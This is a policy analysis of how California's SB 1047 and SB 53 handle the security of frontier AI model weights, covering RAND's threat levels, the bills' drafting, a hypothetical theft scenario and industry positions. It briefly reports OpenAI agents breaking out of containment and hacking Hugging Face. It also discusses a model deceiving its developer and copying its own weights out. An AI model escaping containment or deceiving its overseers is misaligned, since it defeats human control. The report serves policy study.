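# Model Weight Security in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

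## What are the two bills, and why do they deal with model weights?

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills about the companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Both bills mainly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. They also address a narrower problem, the theft of a model's weights.

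### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Nearly everything a model can do comes from these numbers, which are stored in files that people can copy.

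Model weights are worth stealing because they cost a lot to produce and little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once a model exists, the report estimates that processing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) costs half a cent or less. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network into which the weights fit, but RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the weights.

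A company that serves its model over the internet keeps some control over it. Requests pass through the company's computers, so staff can monitor them, block dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who send them. Someone who holds the weights can run the model elsewhere with none of that in the way, and can train it further to strip out whatever refusals the developer built in. Nor can the developer recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. RAND left those models out, since there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anybody may download.)

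RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted potential attackers into five grades of capability. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes the scale as running from opportunistic criminals after money to the best-funded operations of nation-states. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.) RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion and placing an agent among a company's job applicants. Eight of them are probably feasible only for the two strongest grades of attacker. The experts disagreed widely about exotic methods, such as reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, but generally agreed that a company's own people are a significant source of risk.

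RAND judged that if AI kept improving quickly, sufficient security would require companies to invest far more than they seemed set to, and to start at once. Its examples of severe breaches include Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies, which have far more experience of espionage than AI companies do. The danger may also be greater than it appears from public evidence, because most "advanced persistent threats" stay hidden for years. Security specialists use this term for skilled, well-resourced attackers, such as state intelligence services, that work their way into an organisation over time. It does help defenders, though, that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes copying easier to spot, and that most people who work with a model never need to read the raw file.

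Newer sources have not overturned this picture. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale from weights to research know-how. They consider weights easier to protect, since a company can keep them on secured servers, while people can share ideas in conversation. They did not grade actual companies. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing level 2 of RAND's five security levels and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. A lab at level 3 can hold off crime syndicates and insiders, while a lab at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. If the guess is right, most labs could not keep out a determined government. But this is one person's guess, and the speaker conceded that no lab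 states its level publicly.

### SB 1047, from introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, and security was part of the bill from the start. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release for the launch, lists cybersecurity protections alongside safety testing as the basic precautions he wanted developers to take. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, justified the protections by saying that everyone would be at considerable risk if America's adversaries stole a powerful system from a leading lab. The worry was about national security more than trade secrets. The bill would apply to "covered models", chiefly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a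 cost above $100 million. According to Wiener's office, no system that powerful existed yet.

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and in June the bill came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises the version it considered, which would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have had to certify their compliance to the division every year and report safety incidents to it, including theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

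By August, Wiener had made concessions. Nathan Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency under an enlarged Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe, the most common standard in negligence law, rather than give "reasonable assurance" against it. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model would be exempt from the developers' duties. In return for the loss of the division, the public would see redacted versions of developers' safety plans and audit reports.

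The change that mattered most for security limited pre-harm enforcement, meaning state action over inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. Calvin explained that after the amendments, developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that guarded its weights badly would therefore face much less legal risk until harm occurred or was imminent. A court could still order a developer to stop doing something that threatened irreparable injury, but the bar for such orders is high.

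The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The final bill would have required a developer to put reasonable protections in place before training began, and it explicitly required those protections to take advanced persistent threats into account.

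Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection in the veto message (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk environment, in critical decisions or with sensitive data, so that even the most basic functions of a large system would have had to meet stringent standards. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted, but he wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

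Newsom's veto message does not discuss the security clause or mention weights, theft or cybersecurity. The word "security" appears only in the phrase about a false sense of security and in remarks on national security. His reasons for the veto also apply rather poorly to weight theft. The danger of a stolen model depends on what the thief does with it, so it hardly matters where the developer had deployed it. A model's cost is also a fair guide to whether thieves want it, because much of the benefit of stealing a model is avoiding the cost of training one (although thieves would also want a small model that was good at designing pathogens). Newsom's silence on the clause does not mean he approved of it, since he had to accept or reject the whole bill and may have had no view on that part.

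In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that the large labs had made admirable promises that nobody could enforce. This applied to security too, since several large developers had made voluntary promises about cybersecurity.

### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars to advise the state on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that developers, who know their technology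 best, should describe what they do, and outsiders should have some means of checking.

Bommasani and colleagues gave weight security one paragraph, in the transparency chapter of the working group's report. They called it "a clear priority" that the public learn how well developers can secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company, since weights are valuable assets on which many other products depend. For several known defences, such as access controls and systems for detecting insider threats, it was unclear whether the leading developers used them. The working group treated this as a gap in public knowledge and proposed disclosure as the remedy, but its security proposals did not include a minimum standard of protection. It conceded that transparency often fails to produce accountability unless somebody verifies what companies disclose. To address the worry that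 openness helps attackers, it distinguished general facts about a model's risks, which it thought could be public, from details of a specific flaw, which it thought should go first to those who can repair it.

The report also gave reasons to think the stakes had risen since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and in May 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without any safeguards that work by screening users' requests.

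By then, SB 53 already existed as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI labs and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding the bill, and he credited the working group with the new provisions. The largest companies would have to publish their safety and security protocols and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The text shows the working group's influence. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, a developer's protocol had to describe how the developer secured unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The July text also made any unauthorised access to a model's weights a reportable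 incident, even if no harm followed.

That last provision was removed over the summer. A second analysis under the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists many amendments that Wiener had accepted to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments removed the independent audits that were due to start in 2030. They raised the revenue above which a company counts as a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models that they use internally, companies would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also took over incident reports. The "safety and security protocol" became the "frontier AI framework".

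The amendments also limited several kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. Theft of weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas in July the theft itself was enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly used it, the developer might know of the theft and still have nothing to report under this heading. Even if someone were hurt, it could be hard to trace the injury to a stolen copy running on computers the developer cannot see.

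Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect their models, whatever they told the public. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights and then do what they published, but the law does not prescribe how strong the protection has to be.

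## What did each bill require for the security of weights?

The security duty in SB 1047 was a single sentence, section 22603(a)(1) of the final text. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full bill as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Nearly every phrase in section 22603(a)(1) affects how much protection a developer would have owed.

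### SB 1047's clause, phrase by phrase

The duty applied "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. This timing makes sense because developers save copies of a model during training, and a stolen copy from late in the run may be nearly as useful as the final version. The duty also applied to companies that fine-tuned another developer's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, because the bill counted the result as a new covered model.

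The developer then needed "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". The bill did not define these types of protection, but security specialists use "administrative" for rules about staff (such as background checks), "technical" for software and hardware defences (such as encryption), and "physical" for locks and guards. This range suits the threat, since the attacks RAND lists include both exploiting software flaws and bribery. The protections had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. A developer could therefore have failed in its duty even if nobody stole the weights, for instance if an employee secretly removed the safeguards from a model on the company's own servers.

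SB 1047 listed considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety and security protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The security clause required "reasonable" protections, not "reasonable care", but a court would probably have looked at the same considerations. The comparison could have hurt a developer whose security was weaker than its peers', but if the whole industry had weak security, a developer could have argued that it did no worse than anyone else. That argument might have failed, since the bill made the considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

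Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have issued its own guidance every year. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the agency's safety guidance as voluntary and notes that the bill prescribed no specific way to attain adequate cybersecurity. So even SB 1047, the stricter of the two bills, did not set a required level of protection, such as one of RAND's five.

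SB 1047's security duty covered the model and all derivatives "controlled by the developer", and derivatives included exact copies. According to the summary, once a developer releases a model's weights, it does not control the copies that other people use. The security clause therefore did not forbid publishing weights, although a separate clause prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would not have controlled a stolen copy either. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so a developer could have shut down all of its own copies while the stolen one kept running.

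Finally, the protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", including risks from advanced persistent threats. The bill's definition of these attackers covered physical intrusion and deception as well as cyberattacks. A developer could not have excused weak defences by saying it had planned only for ordinary criminals. But the bill did not require developers to defeat a foreign intelligence service, and a court might have accepted that no company could reasonably be expected to do so.

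Matching protection to risk is hard before training because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The developer would have had to judge the risk from earlier models and its own plans. SB 1047 dealt with this partly by requiring developers to re-evaluate their protections every year.

### SB 53's clause

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is the cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by people inside the company or outside it.

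SB 53's wording improves on SB 1047's by explicitly mentioning insiders, but it is narrower in other respects. It does not mention advanced persistent threats, and it covers modification and transfer but not access. Someone who secretly used an unreleased model on the company's own machines, without copying or changing it, would seem to fall outside the clause.

The act also does not define "unreleased". The natural reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer gives them to outsiders, so a model that customers use over the internet would still be covered because they never receive its weights. A company might argue that such a model has been released, since the act elsewhere requires developers to publish a model's "release date". That argument would remove many of the most valuable models from the clause, and a court would probably resist it.

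The clause sets no minimum level of security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This duty also became lighter during drafting. According to the committee's summary, the July version required a description "in specific detail", but the final act omits those words.

A large developer can therefore comply with SB 53 by describing modest security and providing it. The developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about following the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, a cautious company lawyer will prefer vague wording. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by requiring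 a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had met them.

Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, presents SB 53's approach as a strength because it builds accountability into the law without prescriptive mandates. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces the approach to the working group's principle of trusting developers but checking what they disclose. For weight security, however, the act provides little verification. It gives no official the power to inspect a company's defences and does not require anyone outside the company to test them.

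SB 53's framework duty can apply long before deployment, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as focused on the deployment stage. That description fits the transparency reports, which developers publish when they deploy a model. The framework duty also depends on revenue, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model without publishing anything about how it guards the weights. SB 1047 would have covered the same start-up if the computing cost exceeded $100 million.

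### The two texts side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or does large-scale fine-tuning of one | For the framework, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates; for incident reports, all frontier developers |
| When the security duty starts | Before training | Once training has begun, if the developer meets the revenue test |
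| Standard | Reasonable protections, appropriate to the risks, including advanced persistent threats | No minimum; the developer must follow its own framework |
| What the developer publishes | Safety and security protocol and audit reports | Frontier AI framework |
| Permitted redactions | Public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws |
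| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| When weight theft is reportable | If it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | If death or bodily injury results |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations, but only with a listed harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
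| Injunctions over weak security | Available to the Attorney General | No provision |

The redaction rules matter more for security than for most other subjects, because a full account of a company's defences would help attackers. Both bills allow the developer to withhold such details. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General obtain the complete protocol on request. SB 53 requires the developer to describe and justify its redactions, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it gives the Attorney General no express right to read that text.

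SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that concealed a reportable theft of weights would break the law but could not be fined under it.

### A stolen model

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the unreleased weights of a model trained with $200 million worth of computing power. The developer discovers the theft, and nobody has been hurt.

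Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report to the Attorney General any theft of model weights that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help with such an attack, the theft would almost certainly have been reportable. If the developer had barely tested the model, it could have argued that no increase in risk had been demonstrated. The developer would have been the first to decide whether a theft met the standard, and it would have had reasons not to report one.

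Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the spy's theft of its weights, because nobody has been hurt. Two of the other three kinds of critical safety incident also require harm, and the third covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model itself had tricked the developer and copied its weights to an outside computer, the developer might therefore have to report it even before anyone was hurt.

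The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a weight theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. A developer could therefore know that the thieves were about to use the model in an attack and still have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone.

One incident shows how high SB 53's reporting threshold is, although it did not involve stolen weights. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold.

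SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer may then choose to follow those instead. A federal standard might require reports of all weight thefts, which SB 53 does not, but a developer could still choose to follow the state's rules.

The bills differ more in their possible penalties than in their reporting duties. SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one, so the developer in the example could have faced up to $20 million or $60 million. The theft alone would not have proved a violation, because reasonable protections sometimes fail. The violation also had to cause death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or constitute an imminent risk or threat to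 public safety.

No court has tested whether stolen weights would count as stolen property under the bill's penalty clause. The bill's definition of a safety incident supports that reading because it used the words "theft" and "misappropriation" for weights, and the penalty clause also refers to both. But the penalty clause begins with harm to "another human", which suggests that it was meant to cover harm to outsiders, and it would be a little strange to fine a company for being the victim of a theft. If the reading failed, the Attorney General would have needed to show an imminent threat to the public, which would have depended on what the model could do and what the thieves wanted to do with it.

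SB 53 has no penalty for the theft itself. The developer could face a fine if the theft revealed that it had not followed its framework or had misled the public about doing so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or half a percent of the computing cost in the example. The act has no rule for counting violations, so several broken commitments might bring several fines, but twenty maximum fines would be needed to match SB 1047's first penalty.

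Yet SB 53 is stricter in one situation. If a company ignores its published security commitments but no theft occurs, the Attorney General can still seek a fine, because SB 53's penalties, though small, do not require any harm. SB 1047 would have allowed no fine for the same negligence unless it amounted to an imminent threat.

The Attorney General would first need to learn of a violation, and an employee may be the most likely source. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the reporting chapter does. It includes weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property, although a fall in the company's share value does not count. Companies don't have to report anything more under this broader definition, but it helps determine which employees are protected, because the chapter covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk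 of such incidents. An engineer who guards weights against theft should therefore have a good claim to protection, and may tell the Attorney General if the company is breaking its framework.

### Could either text have stopped training?

Under SB 1047, a company that began training a covered model without reasonable protections would have been in violation from the first day. The Attorney General could have gone to court immediately, since the injunction clause did not require any harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets the bill the same way, with an injunction as the only remedy where a lack of reasonable care had not led to critical harm. According to the section-by-section summary, a court could have ordered a developer to modify or stop its behaviour, which would seem to include a training run.

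In practice, a halt to training would have been hard to get. SB 1047 did not require a developer to get a licence or official approval of its security before training started. The Attorney General would have received a redacted protocol by then and could have requested the rest. But the developer's first signed statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after it put the model to use beyond training and evaluation. Without a whistleblower, the state would have had little information beyond the developer's own account. Even a judge who found the security inadequate might have ordered repairs and let the training continue.

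The precondition could have mattered even without a lawsuit. Before spending more than $100 million on a training run, a company would have had good reason to check that its security was defensible, and its lawyers would have insisted on it.

SB 53 does not make security a condition of training, so a company with poor security may train as powerful a model as it likes, as long as it meets its disclosure duties and keeps to its framework. The act can require a pause only if the company has already promised one. If a framework commits the company to stop training whenever its security falls below a stated level, the duty to "comply with" the framework makes that promise legally binding.

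The company can drop the pledge by revising its framework. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the act sets no test for it. The deadline appears to run from the date of the change, so a company might drop its pledge, continue training and tell the public almost a month later. The act does not specify whether a revision counts before it is published. The Attorney General could argue that it does not, since the act requires the company both to publish its framework and to comply with it.

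A company could also leave its pledge in place and break it. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run, and SB 53 does not provide for an injunction against the training. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might try California's general law against unfair competition, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. It is unclear whether a court would use that law to stop a training run. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

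California may adopt a more direct way to stop some AI development. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced a package in December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

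## Where did AI companies stand on each bill?

Anthropic, OpenAI and a coalition of business groups all wrote to California officials about SB 1047, and none objected to the duty to protect model weights. They argued about who would enforce the bill, which level of government should write the rules, and who should pay if a model contributed to a catastrophe. Those arguments still mattered for weight security because the duty to protect weights would have little effect if nobody could enforce it.

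### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee about SB 1047 on 23 July 2024. The bill then still created the Frontier Model Division and required "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. Anthropic did not support that version but promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of Anthropic's proposed changes.

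Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was to pre-harm enforcement, which would have let the state sue for large penalties over a safety plan it considered inadequate, even if the plan had led to no harm. Anthropic thought the state might be wrong about what works, since best practices in AI safety were still a subject of research. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

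Anthropic wanted developers to publish a safety and security protocol but decide its contents themselves. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

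Anthropic proposed many changes to SB 1047 but did not ask to drop the cybersecurity duty. Its proposal would still have left that duty with little force, because the state could not have acted against a company that followed its published security plan, even a weak one, until disaster was imminent.

Two of Anthropic's smaller requests also affected weight security. The bill allowed deletion of a model's weights as a remedy. Anthropic argued that this could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create, and proposed "Full Securing" instead, which meant deleting all but a minimal number of copies and storing those to a high security standard. The remaining copies could still have been stolen, but from fewer places. Anthropic also wanted 15 days rather than 72 hours to report safety incidents, because a short deadline might distract the people dealing with the incident.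 This is a fair concern during a break-in, although a first notice need not be long.

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Governor Newsom about the amended bill. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described the new text as halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal. He believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. He neither endorsed nor opposed the bill, but Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the next day.

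Amodei still had concerns about the audits and about the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". Anthropic could accept the security duty but was uneasy about this power, which was the state's best means of making a company fix weak security before a theft.

In the same letter, Amodei made a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, warning that companies might "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted harder incentives, such as stronger liability or rules on insurance. He thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had better-established practices. By that estimate, the earliest date for such rules was August 2026.

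### OpenAI, other opponents and the bill's supporters

OpenAI (2024) opposed the amended bill in a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that national security is a matter for the federal government, which has the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. If states competed with federal agencies for scarce specialists, he wrote, both would be weaker. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Kwon did not mention the security clause or the theft of weights, but he cited the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies made at the White House in 2023, which included protecting unreleased weights.

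Wiener's office published his reply the same day, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This is slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to enforcement by state agencies, but Kwon did not claim that any of the precautions were unreasonable. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and he pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. Companies could not have escaped the bill by moving their headquarters out of state, because it covered anyone doing business in California.

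Some members of Congress took OpenAI's side. Eight of California's representatives intervened against the bill, which Pho describes as an unusual move.

Business groups were more hostile than either company. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which a coalition sent to legislators before the final vote, called the bill "fundamentally flawed". The coalition objected to liability for what other people do with a model, to the shutdown requirement and to rules that made cloud companies collect information about their customers, but not to securing weights. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, also objected to the bill's approach to liability in a June letter with more than 100 start-up signatories. Silicon Republic reported that it wanted responsibility to rest with the people who abuse AI tools.

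The coalition compared AI developers to engine makers, who should not have to answer for every dangerous car built around their engine. Anthropic had considered a similar comparison in July. It agreed that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist uses a laptop, but thought AI was different because developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests. Neither comparison fits weight theft very well, because a thief can remove the refusals and only the developer can guard its servers. Developers therefore have a weaker case for blaming someone else for theft than for other kinds of misuse.

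Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, argued that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not exist and would burden the open release of models. The bill's security clause did not forbid publishing weights, so liability and the separate limits on risky releases were a greater threat to Meta. Google also objected to the bill.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops large models, broke with most of the industry in August 2024 and said that California should probably pass SB 1047. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, arguing that companies could feasibly test their models for severe risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. That month, former OpenAI employee William Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls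 and stolen its most advanced models. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of weakness that the bill's security clause was meant to correct.

### SB 53: one endorsement and a good deal of silence

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Its best argument was that without a law, a company under pressure from rivals might cut back its safety work and publish less about it, whereas SB 53 would require all the largest developers to disclose.

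SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline and the exclusion of contractors from whistleblower protection. But it leaves out the liability clause, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so it does little to discourage the weak security plans that Amodei had warned Newsom about. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it did not mention this omission, but asked for more detail about companies' tests and mitigations and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

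OpenAI's position is harder to establish because press reports disagree with the official documents. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53 but did not list OpenAI, Meta, Google or Microsoft on either side. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which checked its list on 9 September, did not list those four companies either.

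OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, when the July version of SB 53 was before the legislature. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53. In a public post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) also asked the state to spare small developers, arguing that large firms can absorb the costs of compliance and "early-stage teams often cannot".

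OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but its proposal could have removed much of the bill's substance. Lehane gave the example of a federal agreement under which the government evaluates what models can do. By signing such an agreement, a company could have avoided having to tell Californians how it protects its model weights. The European code does cover security, but European officials would have overseen those commitments.

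Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, later wrote that OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had lobbied against it. The lobbying claim may well be right, because a company can lobby without registering a position and, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, critics were making their case mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public.

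OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The final version of SB 53 lets companies follow a designated federal standard for reporting incidents, but it doesn't let them follow the European code instead. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed this path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step.

Companies could also leave public opposition to their trade groups. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and Microsoft belongs to the Business Software Alliance. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists both groups as opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced a letter on the September text from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The three groups would drop their opposition only if the legislature amended the bill further.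 They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations.

In their letter, the groups also argued against disclosure on security grounds. They feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the confidential risk summaries that companies must send to the state. They also preferred that companies not have to justify redactions that protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, argued that even explaining what a company had removed might expose a vulnerability, though parts of its argument address an earlier draft. These are reasons to word disclosures carefully and guard them well. None of the groups argued that developers should be allowed to leave their weights unprotected.

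The three groups disagreed with OpenAI about small developers. They thought the bill should cover any model that posed a catastrophic risk, whatever its developer's revenue, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build powerful models. Their position was reasonable for weight security, because a start-up with a frontier model and a small security team would be an attractive target.

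### Who should decide how much security is enough?

The best reason to let developers set the standard is that they know their own systems and can change their practices quickly, whereas a state rule might lock in a poor practice. In 2024, Anthropic described safety protocols as "wet clay". This argument is strong for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which were new. It is weaker for security, because organisations have protected valuable files for decades and RAND had already set out five levels of protection for weights. Developers also have too little incentive to protect the public. A company loses money if a competitor steals its model, but if a terrorist group steals it, most of the harm falls on other people. Anthropic itself wrote that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

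OpenAI's case for federal control is stronger for weight theft than for most other subjects in the bills. The most capable thieves work for foreign intelligence services, and federal agencies know far more about them than California agencies do. A single national rule would also be simpler to follow than fifty state rules, but Congress had still not passed one when OpenAI raised the subject again in 2026. California does not need secret intelligence to require background checks or encryption. Where it lacks expertise, it can use federal guidance, as SB 1047 would have done and as Amodei suggested.

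Whether the state should act before or after harm matters most for weights, and Wiener had the better argument on this. Anthropic wanted the threat of liability after a catastrophe to make companies careful beforehand. This works only if a court can connect the catastrophe to a fault in the developer's precautions. That may be impossible after a theft, because the attack could come years later and the attackers will not say whose model they used. Damages also cannot bring back the weights. The best counterargument is that a state acting before harm has to guess which precautions matter, and companies may neglect better ones while complying. California could reduce that risk by requiring only well-established precautions, which would stop many thieves, though probably not the most capable.

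### OpenAI's request in August 2026

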